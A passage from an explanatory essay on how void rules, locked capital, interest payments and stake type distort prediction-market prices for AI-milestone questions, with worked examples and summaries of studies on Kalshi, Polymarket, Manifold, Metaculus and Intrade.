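- V = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

| If the question is void | Formula | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|
| All trades reversed (Manifold) or no score (Metaculus) | Y / (Y + N) | 42 cents |
| Payout at the last price (Kalshi), if the price has not moved | Y / (1 − V) | 42 cents |
| Even split (Polymarket) | Y + ½V | 44 cents |
| Default to No (the Arena market) | Y | 35 cents |

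Every trader here believes the milestone has a 50% chance, but no rule gives a price of 50 cents.

In practice, the Kalshi price would move before the contract closed. If the milestone had clearly happened but the official test no longer existed, YES might last trade at 80 cents. If it clearly hadn't happened, YES might last trade at 20 cents. The price today would then be 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.025 × 0.2, or 47.5 cents, which is much closer to the true probability. But once traders expect a void, nothing ties the price to the event, and whoever trades last can influence the payout, so Kalshi has good reason to keep the power to ignore the last price.

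### When voiding favours one side

The gap under a refund comes entirely from the difference between 30% and 5%. If 17.5% of questions ended up void whether or not the milestone happened, *Y* and *N* would both be 41.25% and the price would be 50 cents. In general, if *v₁* is the chance of a void when the milestone happens and *v₀* the chance when it doesn't, then

odds in the price = true odds × (1 − v₁) / (1 − v₀)

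where odds are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. In the example the last factor is 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74. A reader who sees 42 cents can convert it to odds of 0.74, divide by 0.74 and recover even odds.

The other rules distort the price even when voiding is equally likely whether or not the milestone happens. An even split pulls the price towards 50 cents. If a milestone has a 10% chance and a fifth of questions are voided regardless of the outcome, a YES share is worth 18 cents, with 8 cents coming from the chance that the question resolves YES and 10 cents from the chance that it is voided. A default to No lowers the price whenever a question could lose its source even though the milestone happens.

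Voiding can also favour YES. Dreev imagines a creator who opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. If they don't arrive, the creator raises doubts about what "aliens" meant and suggests that refunding everyone would be fairest. One commenter on the essay described how a trader could do something similar by noticing an ambiguity, betting on the cheaper side without asking about it, and demanding N/A if the ruling goes the wrong way. If an AI milestone has a 10% chance and the creator voids the market in 60% of the cases where it doesn't happen, the market resolves NO only 36% of the time, so YES is worth 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.36), or 22 cents.

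Dreev's rule of thumb is that N/A may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise under each outcome. The correction factor equals 1 under the same condition.

In an extreme case, a question can realistically resolve only Yes or Annulled, a problem Metaculus warns question writers about. "Has any company secretly built AGI?" could be one such question, since a leak could prove that a company had, but nothing could prove that none had. *N* is then zero, and the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the secret project is.

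### The same event under different rules

A Kalshi contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a certain date shows how much the rule can matter. Traders had exchanged about $21.7 million in it by 28 February 2026, when reports emerged that he had been killed. Many expected YES to pay $1, but the published terms had an exception for death, and Kalshi settled at the last price before his death, according to Breen in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi also refunded fees and net losses, which the terms did not require, though some traders disputed that they had been fully compensated. A similar contract on PredictIt, another American market, had no such exception and resolved YES.

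Suppose that traders had given Khamenei a 10% chance of leaving office alive before the deadline and a 20% chance of dying in office first. A contract that counted death would have been worth 30 cents. Under Kalshi's terms, the price *p* would have satisfied *p* = 0.10 + 0.20*p*, which gives 12.5 cents. A journalist who compared the two prices would have seen what looked like a sharp disagreement, although both groups of traders held the same beliefs.

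Two days after the reports, Kalshi filed an amendment to write the exception into Rule 6.3. The exception applies when the main subject of any contract dies, so it would also cover a contract on who will run an AI company.

### Why AI questions are exposed

AI milestones depend on tests, which don't last long in this field. The Loebner Prize lapsed, and according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, its final contest, in 2019, had a dramatically different format from the earlier ones.

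Benchmarks can also stop being useful while their scores are still public. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model could fix real software bugs. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A resolver with a question about a 95% score on it could reasonably accept the published number, look for a replacement or void the question.

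Epoch AI revised Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, so forecasts made before the revision were about a slightly different test. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. A question about which model will lead on Tier 4 in 2028 may therefore have nothing left to measure.

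Companies can also change before a question resolves. OpenAI bought io, designer Jony Ive's hardware company, so a contract on "io's first product" would have needed to specify whether an OpenAI product counted. The platform itself may also stop trading, as Intrade, once the best-known prediction market, did in 2013.

This matters more for longer questions. A source with a 5% chance of disappearing each year has a 40% chance of disappearing within ten years. If a milestone were certain to happen in the tenth year, a contract that defaulted to No when its source disappeared would be worth only 60 cents.

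The direction of the bias depends on whether sources disappear more often when AI advances quickly. They probably do for questions about a particular benchmark, because strong models get near-perfect scores on it and its organisers move on to something harder. But if AI stagnated, funding for testing it might run out, and a resolver who saw an AI doing most people's jobs would be reluctant to void a question about AGI just because a contest had closed. The direction is therefore much less clear for broadly worded questions.

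### Question 73

Metaculus' question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is one of the site's oldest. In December 2024 it had 791 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 60%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 40% to 75%. It had closed to new forecasts but had not yet been resolved.

By then nobody had run the Loebner contest for five years. Metaculus staff could reasonably resolve the question as "no", because no machine had won the silver medal. They could also void it, or apply the policy on defunct sources and accept a similar test, for which the 2025 experiment with GPT-4.5 was an obvious candidate.

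This makes the 60% hard to interpret. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that staff would accept a substitute test, a 25% chance that they would insist on the medal and resolve no, and a 25% chance that they would void the question. If she is 90% sure that a machine would pass a substitute test in time, *Y* is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and *N* is 0.05 + 0.25, or 0.30. Her best forecast is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%, well below her 90% confidence in the machine.

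Metaculus did void a narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolving it as Ambiguous in March 2025. The question opened two years after the last contest and attracted only five forecasters. Their median was July 2031, and they put just 0.5% on any date after 2100. A contest that has ended can't award a medal, so a forecaster who took the wording literally should have put nearly all her probability after 2100. But if she expected Metaculus to void the question unless the contest returned, that forecast would have gained her nothing, and it made sense to forecast as if the contest would return. The five may also not have known that it had ended.

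Other questions depend on the same lapsed standard. In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters estimated a delay of 1.3 years between that test and AGI. Without an agreed date for the silver test, nobody can measure the delay. Question 3479, on "weakly general" AI, is safer because it requires only a test of the Loebner type.

### How often questions end up void

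Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions across all topics, according to Bosse and colleagues. For their machine-written questions, they estimate about 4%, based on three cases in a hand-checked sample of 100, with a plausible range from 1% to 8%. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. In the other two, the named sources didn't publish the required figures.

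An AI question that runs for ten years is probably more likely to be voided than those short, pre-screened questions, but there are few published figures for AI questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 AI questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. The other 42 included questions that were still open, so 38% is only an upper limit on the share that had been voided.

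Popular questions can also be voided. Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* after it had drawn 185 forecasters and a median of August 2032. The question was voided even though forecasters on a related question gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat professional human forecasters in a tournament by 2030.

Automated resolvers may answer yes or no to questions that should be voided, leaving the reader no sign that anything was wrong. The system that Bosse and colleagues tested voided only five of 1,499 questions, or 0.3%, although their human check suggested that about 4% should have been voided. All five voids came from the Claude agent that broke ties, and the three Gemini agents alone would have voided none.

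### What a question writer can do

Kalshi's *OAIHARDWARE*, a contract on what kind of device OpenAI and Ive will launch first, has most of the useful protections. It covers io "or its successor entity following acquisition by OpenAI". It names 13 acceptable sources, including several newspapers, so losing one would hardly matter. If the partnership dissolves without a device, every category resolves to No. Rule 6.3(b) covers anything else.

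Even so, the text is ambiguous, because one clause refers to the first product "publicly released" and another to the first "publicly announced". If OpenAI announced glasses and then released a pendant, the question could resolve to either category. Neither the successor clause nor the default would settle which, because nothing would have disappeared.

A fallback test is harder to specify than a fallback company. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* relies on a Turing test arranged through Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, "or an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". If the result is ambiguous, the moderators may decide by consensus or resolve N/A. This fallback is better than none, but "equivalent" leaves much to the moderators' judgment. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a fallback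 there should be a result that someone else already publishes.

Question writers should choose the default resolution based on which outcome is more likely to make the source disappear. Defaulting to No is simple and suits a contract like the one on OpenAI's device, where a dissolved partnership means there will be no product. It is a poor choice for a benchmark that is likely to be retired if AI does well on it. In that case, a named panel could decide whether the ability existed, with a refund as the last resort.

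When a question turns out to be partly true, its creator on Manifold can resolve it to a percentage, which Dreev prefers to N/A. If a model passed three of four equally important tests before the fourth was abandoned, 75% would be a defensible result, and traders who had been nearly right would keep most of their gains.

A commenter on Dreev's essay suggested opening a second market on whether the first will resolve N/A. A reader could then multiply the first market's refund price by the chance that it isn't voided to get the chance that it resolves yes. In the worked example, the refund price is 42.4 cents and the chance of a void is 17.5%, so the chance of a yes is 0.424 × 0.825, or 35%. To find the 50% chance of the milestone itself, the reader would still have to judge how much of the voiding happens in cases where AI succeeds.

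## Correcting a market price for locked capital

Someone who buys a share in a 2030 milestone ties up her money until the contract settles, unless she sells it to another trader first. In the meantime, she loses the interest that money could have earned elsewhere. The lost interest hardly matters for a contract that settles next week, but over several years it can account for most of the price of a share in an unlikely milestone.

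### One trader's choice

Suppose a trader believes that a milestone has probability *q*, and a YES contract costs *p*. For every dollar she spends on YES she expects to get back *q*/*p* dollars. If she saves the dollar instead, at an annual rate *r* for the *T* years until settlement, it grows to (1 + *r*)^*T*. Call this growth factor *β*. Buying YES beats saving only if

q / p > β, or q > pβ

A NO contract costs 1 − *p* and pays with probability 1 − *q*, so buying NO beats saving only if

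(1 − q) / (1 − p) > β, or q < 1 − (1 − p)β

If her belief falls between these two limits, she should leave her money where it is. The range between them is the no-trade band, and its width is *β* − 1 whatever the price.

Take a contract that settles in four years on a platform that pays no interest, and a savings rate of 4%. Then *β* is 1.17 and the band is 17 points wide:

| Price of YES | She buys NO if she believes less than | She buys YES if she believes more than |
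|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | never | 11.7% |
| 20 cents | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| 50 cents | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| 80 cents | 76.6% | 93.6% |
| 90 cents | 88.3% | never |

In the first row, NO costs 90 cents. Even if the trader is certain that the milestone won't happen, she gets $1 after four years, while 90 cents in savings would have grown to $1.05. She would match savings by buying at 85.5 cents and do worse at any higher price, so a YES price of up to 14.5 cents is consistent with a zero chance of the milestone.

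Someone still has to buy YES for there to be a price. But the buyers can be a few optimists or gamblers, because no sensible trader would bet against them at those prices.

Traders can sell before settlement, but this mostly passes the problem of locked capital to the next buyer, who makes the same calculation with fewer years left. If nobody's beliefs change, the highest sensible price for a NO share that is certain to pay out rises from 85.5 cents with four years left to 88.9 with three and 96.2 with one. The matching YES price falls from 14.5 cents to 11.1 and then 3.8. A reader of an AGI contract's price chart could easily mistake this fall for growing scepticism.

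Over very long periods trading should stop. A new YES and a new NO together cost $1 and pay $1. If *β* is above 2, a buyer certain of YES and a buyer certain of NO will each pay less than 50 cents for their side, so both would rather save. *β* reaches 2 in just under 18 years at 4% a year, and in just over seven at 10%, which is roughly what American shares have returned over the long run.

### Why the discount can't apply to both sides

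Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price of a contract as

P = E[X] · D(τ)

E[X] is the chance that the contract pays, and D(τ) is what traders will pay today for a dollar that is certain to arrive after a time τ. If savings earn 4% a year and the wait is four years, D is 1/*β*, or 0.855. This suggests correcting the price by dividing it by D.

The formula can't hold for YES and NO at the same time. If a milestone had a 50% chance, each side would cost 42.7 cents and the pair 85.5 cents. But a trader on Polymarket can merge one YES and one NO into a dollar without waiting for the outcome, so traders would profit by buying and merging pairs until the two prices added up to $1.

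So if one side sells at a discount, the other side must cost more than its probability. With an unlikely milestone the discount falls on NO, where nearly all the money sits, and YES becomes too expensive:

p = 1 − (1 − q) D

If the true chance is 2%, NO is worth 0.98 × 0.855, or 83.8 cents, and YES costs 16.2 cents. Dividing 16.2 by 0.855 gives 19%, which is further from the true chance than the price itself. The right correction inverts the formula for the NO price to give *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)/D, which is also the lower edge of the no-trade band.

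A Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 shows the effect largely separated from traders' beliefs about the event. For months, NO traded at around 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes point out that $1,000 of NO at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after most of a year. That is about the interest a patient lender would want, so the price may reflect the wait for payment rather than a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

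The people buying YES at 4 cents didn't necessarily believe the event would happen either. If traders badly wanted to bet on something else, such as an election, the holders of NO might sell cheaply to free their cash. The price of YES would then rise, and its owners could sell at a profit. The price of a contract on AGI could rise in the same way, for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### Why prices drift towards 50%

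At a YES price of 20 cents, the band in the table reaches 13.6 points below the price but only 3.4 points above it. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, traces this asymmetry to the money each side has at risk. A YES buyer puts up 20 cents, and a NO buyer puts up 80. A trader who can buy YES for 18 cents and thinks it is worth 20 expects an 11.1% return, while a trader who can buy NO for 80 cents and thinks it is worth 82 expects only 2.5%. Over a few years, only the first is likely to find the two-cent mistake worth correcting.

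As the wait gets longer, more NO buyers than YES buyers drop out of a market priced at 20 cents, which raises the price. The reverse happens at 80 cents. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the no-trade band by adding time to Manski's model of traders who bet everything they have. They proved that a small increase in *β* pushes the price towards 50% as long as traders' beliefs cluster around a single peak. In their simulations of 10,000 traders, the effect also appeared with more cautious bettors and was strongest at prices near 0% and 100%.

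They then looked at 512,612 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007, mostly about sport and politics. Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts that traded at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger for prices more than 100 days before settlement than for later ones.

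Page and Clemen's paper supports the claim that long contracts are more biased, but it doesn't give the range of 4.7 to 10.9 points that later writers often quote for contracts with more than 100 days to run. The 4.7 is the gap between price and payout rate at 20 cents across all horizons (20 minus 15.3). The 10.9 looks like the payout rate for political contracts at 20 cents, where the gap is 9.1 points. Anyone who subtracts 10.9 points from the price of an AGI contract is therefore probably using a misread number.

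Trading on this bias by buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. A trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. Page and Clemen think such high rates are possible for people who like to bet often, since money locked in one contract can't go into the next. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

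Their model also wrongly implies that nobody would pay more than 1/*β* for any contract. People on Intrade traded at prices near zero and one long before settlement, and those extreme prices were quite well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that people who still trade at such prices may be gambling for fun, or may want to send a message through the price. The second motive seems plausible for contracts about AGI, which journalists quote and many people care about.

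### What near-certain contracts reveal

A NO contract might trade at 90 cents because traders doubt it will pay out or because they don't want to wait for settlement. To isolate the effect of waiting, Gebele and Matthes took Polymarket markets that ran for at least two weeks and in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, excluding markets that later reversed sharply. For each length of time to settlement, they used only the highest prices, reasoning that traders doubt the most expensive contracts least. The remaining gap between those prices and a dollar is mostly the cost of waiting.

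They convert this gap into an annual rate of return. For example, a contract that is certain to pay $1 and costs 98 cents six months before settlement returns 2.04% over the half-year, or 4.1% a year. Averaged over all horizons, the annual rate was 3.06%, 4.36% or 6.89%, depending on how far below the highest price they set the cutoff.

Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the apparent error, measured as the gap between outcome and price, grew by about 1.7 points for every 100 extra days to settlement, or about 6 points over a year. Correcting prices for the cost of waiting reduced this slope by 47.8% with the lowest rate and by 87.6% with the highest. The results held when the rate was estimated on one set of events and applied to others.

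There are reasons to trust the lower figure more. Setting the cutoff further below the top price includes contracts that traders had some real doubts about, so the 6.89% rate probably contains a little doubt as well as impatience. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that leftover doubt pushes their rates up. Leaving out markets that later reversed also removes cases in which the doubters were right, which makes the remaining contracts look more underpriced than they did to traders at the time. This effect is probably larger for long contracts, which have more time to reverse.

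The correction also improves overall accuracy only slightly. For contracts with more than 180 days to run, it reduced calibration error by 20% but improved the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Most of the error in distant forecasts comes from uncertainty about what will happen rather than from miscalibration. The longest time category in the data starts at 180 days, so applying the correction to a contract on AGI in 2035 means assuming that the pattern continues well beyond most of the data.

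### A simulated market

Real markets differ in more than length, so Maresca, in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tried to hold everything else constant by using language models as traders. In each of 400 simulated markets, ten copies of GPT-5.2 started with $10,000 each and traded for ten rounds. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know which, but each privately saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability. Half of the markets would resolve in four days and the other half in two years. After trading, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset, which paid 8% over the two years, or a risky one with an expected return of 20%.

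When the wait was two years instead of four days, the average error in the final price rose from about 2.0 points to 2.8, an increase of 0.72 points. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted about 6. Paying 8% interest on contracts removed 83% of the observed increase. The longer wait had a much larger effect on participation. Traders held 74.9% of their wealth in contracts in the four-day markets but only 16.9% in the two-year ones, and paying interest raised the two-year share to 61.6%.

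The 0.72-point increase depends on using the last traded price. If Maresca uses the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead, the increase is 0.40 points and could easily be due to chance. The 0.72 figure also measures error in either direction, so some of it may be noise rather than a drift towards 50%.

The traders' behaviour was a bit odd too. When a guaranteed 8% return is available, nobody should pay more than 92.6 cents for a contract and hold it to the end, however sure they are that it will pay out. Final prices were so close to the truth that some traders must often have done this, unless they hoped to resell. That would help explain why the bias was small, and a human with real savings might be less willing to overpay. Maresca also dropped the models he had told to be very cautious, because they hardly traded and he wanted to study active traders. This leaves out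 some of the traders whom locked capital deters.

### Why the estimates differ

At the annual rates from Gebele and Matthes, a NO share certain to pay a dollar in two years would sell for 5.9 to 12.5 cents less than a dollar. That range includes the 6 points from Antweiler's model, and even its low end is many times larger than the 0.72 points in the simulation.

The Intrade figures imply even higher rates. If waiting alone explains why contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, then *β* was about 1.06. The average market lasted 205 days, so traders must have required a return of at least 11% a year. The same calculation for political markets gives at least 17%. Either Intrade's traders were very impatient, or something besides locked capital was pushing prices towards 50%.

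Burgi, Deng and Whelan found that modest disagreement between traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities could reproduce the overpricing of unlikely events on Kalshi, so both are good candidates for the other cause. Traders usually disagree more about distant events than near ones, so the effect of disagreement could look just like that of locked capital. In the simulation, neither cause could have much effect because the traders all received good evidence of the same kind, and this is probably one reason its bias is so small.

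Paying interest on positions removes only the part of the bias that comes from locked capital. If people like buying cheap contracts on exciting events, a contract on AGI next year will stay overpriced even on a platform that pays a good interest rate.

### Interest on positions

Kalshi announced in October 2024 that it would pay 4.05% a year on open positions as well as cash. Maresca gives a rate of 3.25% in February 2026, and a Kalshi help page online in March lists 3.50% for accounts that meet a minimum balance.

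Polymarket pays a 4.00% annualized "Holding Reward" in certain markets, from its own treasury. It samples the value of each position hourly and pays out daily. Polymarket can change the rate at any time. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*, the programme began with political and geopolitical markets such as the 2028 presidential election, and none of the examples in the article are about AI. Anyone using a Polymarket price for an AI milestone should check whether that contract earns the reward.

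If the platform pays interest at rate *i* and the trader reinvests it, the growth factor becomes ((1 + *r*)/(1 + *i*))^*T*. The table gives the highest YES price that is consistent with a zero chance:

| What the trader gives up, and what the platform pays | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in savings, no interest | 3.8 cents | 14.5 cents | 32.4 cents |
| 4% in savings, 3.5% interest | 0.5 cents | 1.9 cents | 4.7 cents |
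| 10% in shares, 3.5% interest | 5.9 cents | 21.6 cents | 45.6 cents |

Interest removes nearly all of the problem for someone who would otherwise keep the money in savings, but much less of it for someone who would otherwise buy shares. The last row overstates the problem somewhat, since part of the return on shares is a reward for risk, and a certain NO carries hardly any risk. Still, good traders have other uses for their money, including other contracts, and an accurate price depends on their knowledge.

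Interest on a Kalshi position also isn't quite as good as interest on savings. It is paid on the position's current value, so the payments shrink when the price falls, and a trader who turns out to be wrong loses the original stake.

Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and that the discount on Kalshi grew less with time to resolution. Kalshi's interest payments should have this effect, but the two platforms also differ in their customers, fees and rules. The paper also describes how Polymarket's reward could increase the discount in markets without it, which could include most AI contracts. A trader who can collect 4% with little risk by holding both YES and NO in a rewarded market may want a higher return before she puts money into an unrewarded one. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see clear signs of this in the data.

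Antweiler proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which the operator invests traders' money in a diversified portfolio with returns that suit each trader's appetite for risk. Someone who would otherwise hold shares could then bet on a climate outcome in 2050 without giving up investment returns. The problem doesn't arise on Metaculus, where forecasters put up no money. A commenter on *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* notes that Manifold had a loan system for a long time.

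### Linked outcomes

When exactly one of several possible answers to a question will be right, such as which company will be first to announce AGI, Polymarket has a way to release part of a trader's money early. Suppose there are three companies, A, B and C, and a trader holds NO on A and NO on B. One of her contracts pays $1 if A or B is first, and both pay if C is first. Together they are worth the same as $1 in cash plus one YES on C, so Polymarket lets her convert them into that.

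The cost of waiting now applies to one remaining contract instead of every NO she owns. Gebele and Matthes show that if she holds NO on *m* outcomes that are almost certain to fail, the average discount on each is (1 − D)/*m*. With eight companies and a four-year wait at 4%, the average discount falls from 14.5 cents to about 2.1. In their data, events with six to eight outcomes did trade closer to a dollar than events with three to five.

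Someone who wants a date for AGI can use this by offering one outcome for each year, plus one for "later or never". Separate contracts on "before 2027", "before 2028" and so on give the same information but don't qualify, because several of them can resolve YES.

### When a dollar is worth more in one outcome than the other

The correction so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same whichever way the contract resolves. That is reasonable for an election but much less so for AGI. If machines made most things very cheap, a few hundred dollars of winnings might hardly matter, but they might matter a great deal to someone who had just lost their job or who could invest in a booming economy.

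Let *u* be the value of a dollar if the milestone happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is *q* is willing to bet either way when

p = qu / (qu + 1 − q)

If everyone believes the chance is 30% and a dollar is worth half as much after AGI (*u* = 0.5), the price is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6 cents. If a dollar is worth twice as much (*u* = 2), the price is 0.60/1.30, or 46.2 cents, even though everyone still believes the chance is 30%. An office worker who buys YES as insurance against losing her income pushes the price up, and someone who expects money to stop mattering pushes it down. Nobody has measured *u*, and traders surely disagree about it, so the best a reader can do is try a few values.

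For extinction, *u* is zero. A YES contract can never pay anyone, so its fair price is zero even for someone who thinks extinction is almost certain. If such a market trades at 5 cents, the price comes from locked capital, gambling and joke bets. Less dramatic questions have the same problem, since someone who expects disaster shortly after AI reaches some level of ability has little reason to buy YES on AI reaching it. She wouldn't have long to spend the money.

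People who expect AGI soon also tend to expect higher returns on other investments. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 60% chance within four years and expects her AI shares to double in that time. She will buy YES only below 30 cents, whereas she would pay up to 51 cents if her alternative were savings at 4%. A sceptic who expects nothing unusual compares the contract with his savings account, so he will buy NO for a much smaller expected gain. The sceptic's opinion therefore has more influence on the price, which works against the usual overpricing of unlikely events.

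### Shares and bonds as rival bets

Shares have some advantages over contracts for betting on AI. They have no deadline or resolution criteria, their market is enormous, and an investor can sell at any time without waiting for a resolver. But their price is hard to convert into a probability. AGI might make one company very rich and ruin another, or governments might take most of the profits. A rise in chip makers' shares could also mean only that investors expect high chip sales.

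In early 2023 several economists argued that interest rates were a better place to look. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die soon have even less. Both groups would rather spend or borrow, which pushes up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. In the simplest textbook version,

real rate ≈ impatience + growth in consumption + yearly chance of extinction

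With 1% for impatience and 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If people were sure of 20% growth, it would be about 21%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. At the time, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2% above inflation. The economists concluded that investors were not expecting AI to bring either explosive growth or a high risk of extinction for decades.

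The interest-rate argument avoids several problems with contracts. Nobody has to define AGI, the payout doesn't depend on a committee, and the risk of extinction affects the price today. Critics replied mainly that believers didn't have enough money to set the price. Even if investors with a trillion dollars expected AGI soon and bought shares in AI and chip companies, they could buy only a small part of those industries, and everyone else would happily sell to them at higher prices. Shares were also a better bet for believers than interest rates, so any effect should appear in share prices first.

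The economists answered that a market can be right without most investors being right, since the best-informed people have the most to gain from trading, and that the market for government debt is far too large to have the simple mistakes found in small prediction markets. This is a fair point about markets in general, but it assumes that some large investors had thought carefully about AGI, and the critics noted that financial analysts at the time almost never mentioned it. Low real rates were good evidence of what investors believed, weighted by wealth, but not of how much they knew about AI. Higher rates wouldn't show how much they knew either, because government borrowing and many other things also move rates.

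### A bet paid in advance

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would destroy the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it doesn't. Because Caplan paid upfront, Yudkowsky, who expects doom, can spend the money while he is still alive, and Caplan expects to be around to collect.

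The probability implied by the stakes depends on what Caplan could earn elsewhere, because he pays $100 now and waits 13 years for a chance at $200. Without interest, he comes out ahead if he thinks the chance of doom, *q*, is under 50%. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to $129, so he should accept only if 200 × (1 − *q*) is more than 129, which means *q* is below about 35%. If he could earn 5.5%, the bet would be worthwhile only if he thought doom was impossible. For Yudkowsky, the bet is a loan at 5.5% above inflation that he doesn't have to repay if the world ends.

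So a bet paid in advance still includes an interest rate, which the reader has to choose before calculating a probability. It also requires Caplan to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally solve this by making Yudkowsky deposit the $200 at the start, but that would defeat the purpose of the bet, which was to give him money to spend before the end of the world. This makes the bet hard to turn into a contract that strangers can trade.

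### Making the correction

To correct a market price for locked capital, a reader needs the time to settlement, the interest the platform pays on that contract, and the rate traders could earn elsewhere. That last rate is the hardest to find. One solution is to use as a control the price of a contract on the same platform that has a similar deadline but concerns something practically impossible. Gebele and Matthes found such a contract on whether the Earth is flat.

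Suppose the impossible event trades at 6 cents and a contract on an AI milestone with the same deadline trades at 20. The control's NO costs 94 cents, so D is 0.94. The AI contract's NO costs 80 cents, so its corrected estimate is 1 − 0.80/0.94, or 14.9%. This method accounts for interest and fees as well as impatience. People may buy an absurd contract as a joke, though, so it is better to use two or three controls and take the one with the lowest YES price.

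The correction matters most for prices below about 20 cents or above about 80. Near 50 cents the band is equally wide on both sides, so the price needs no adjustment, although it is still a vague guide to what people believe. For a contract at 3 cents with four years left and no interest, the formula gives a negative number, which means that whoever set the price wanted less than 4% a year. The reader can conclude only that the chance is small.

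Question writers can do more than readers by shortening the wait. A contract on whether AI will reach a particular milestone by the end of next year has a much narrower band than one on AGI by 2035, and its result may be useful evidence about the longer question. If the long question is necessary, the writer should put it on a platform that pays interest on positions and, where the platform allows it, offer the years as linked outcomes. Opening a control contract with the same deadline costs very little and would show every reader the discount directly.

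## Comparing real money, play money and points

Locked capital distorts prices only where forecasters must put up a stake to take part. Play money and points weaken or remove this bias, but they introduce others, because the stake affects who forecasts and which questions they find worth their time.

### What each stake rewards

A trader who is right on Kalshi or Polymarket earns cash, which pays for research and attracts people with capital. Some of these traders are hedgers, such as an office worker who buys YES on AGI as insurance and will pay more than the fair price. Far more are gamblers, since sport makes up most of Kalshi's trading volume. An AI researcher with $500 has much less influence on the price than a gambler with $50,000.

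Mana is scarce only inside Manifold. Users can earn it by trading well, but Manifold also gives them up to 25 mana a day for making predictions on consecutive days, and 1,000 for referring a new user. An older version of the site's rules let users turn mana into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. One trader jokingly bet 23 mana on a later date for AGI because an advert for Microsoft's Copilot had failed to show a use for AI. At the donation rate, that bet was worth 23 cents. Small bets like this let people express a loyalty or an opinion at almost no cost.

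Earning points on Metaculus takes time but no money, but Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the period the question was open and awards it only after the question resolves. If she gives an event a 70% chance throughout that period while everyone else gives it 40%, and the event happens, she leads the others by 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.4), or 56 points, on Metaculus's logarithmic scale. If she moved from 40% to 70% only in the last year of a ten-year question, she leads by 5.6 points.

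Metaculus's points system rewards people who forecast early and keep updating. Someone with a few hours a week will also collect points much sooner from questions that resolve within months. A question about 2035 probably has many forecasts that nobody has updated for years, which is one reason the Community Prediction gives more weight to recent ones.

### Does money improve forecasts?

Many economists assumed that people forecast better when they risk their own money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. They recorded the last price before noon on game day from TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, a free site with play money.

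The favourites on TradeSports won 135 games and those on NewsFutures won 139. Favourites were priced at about 65 cents on both sites, which almost exactly matches how often they won. The average error, measured as the price of the team that lost, was 43.9 points with real money and 43.6 with play money. The 0.3-point difference had a standard error of 1.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

Their explanation is that real money gives people more reason to look for information, but also gives the rich more influence, whether they earned their money by forecasting or inherited it. On NewsFutures, the only way to get rich was to be right repeatedly, and some traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance. The play money had some real value, because the richest players could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The argument about wealth is weaker for Manifold, where users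 can also buy mana.

Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures, but the study's design was fair and the prices were public. The larger problem is that football suits play money very well, because the teams' form is widely reported, nobody disputes who won, and a forecast made at noon is settled by evening. A later statistical comparison found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport, perhaps because information on those subjects is harder to find.

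### The same questions on different sites

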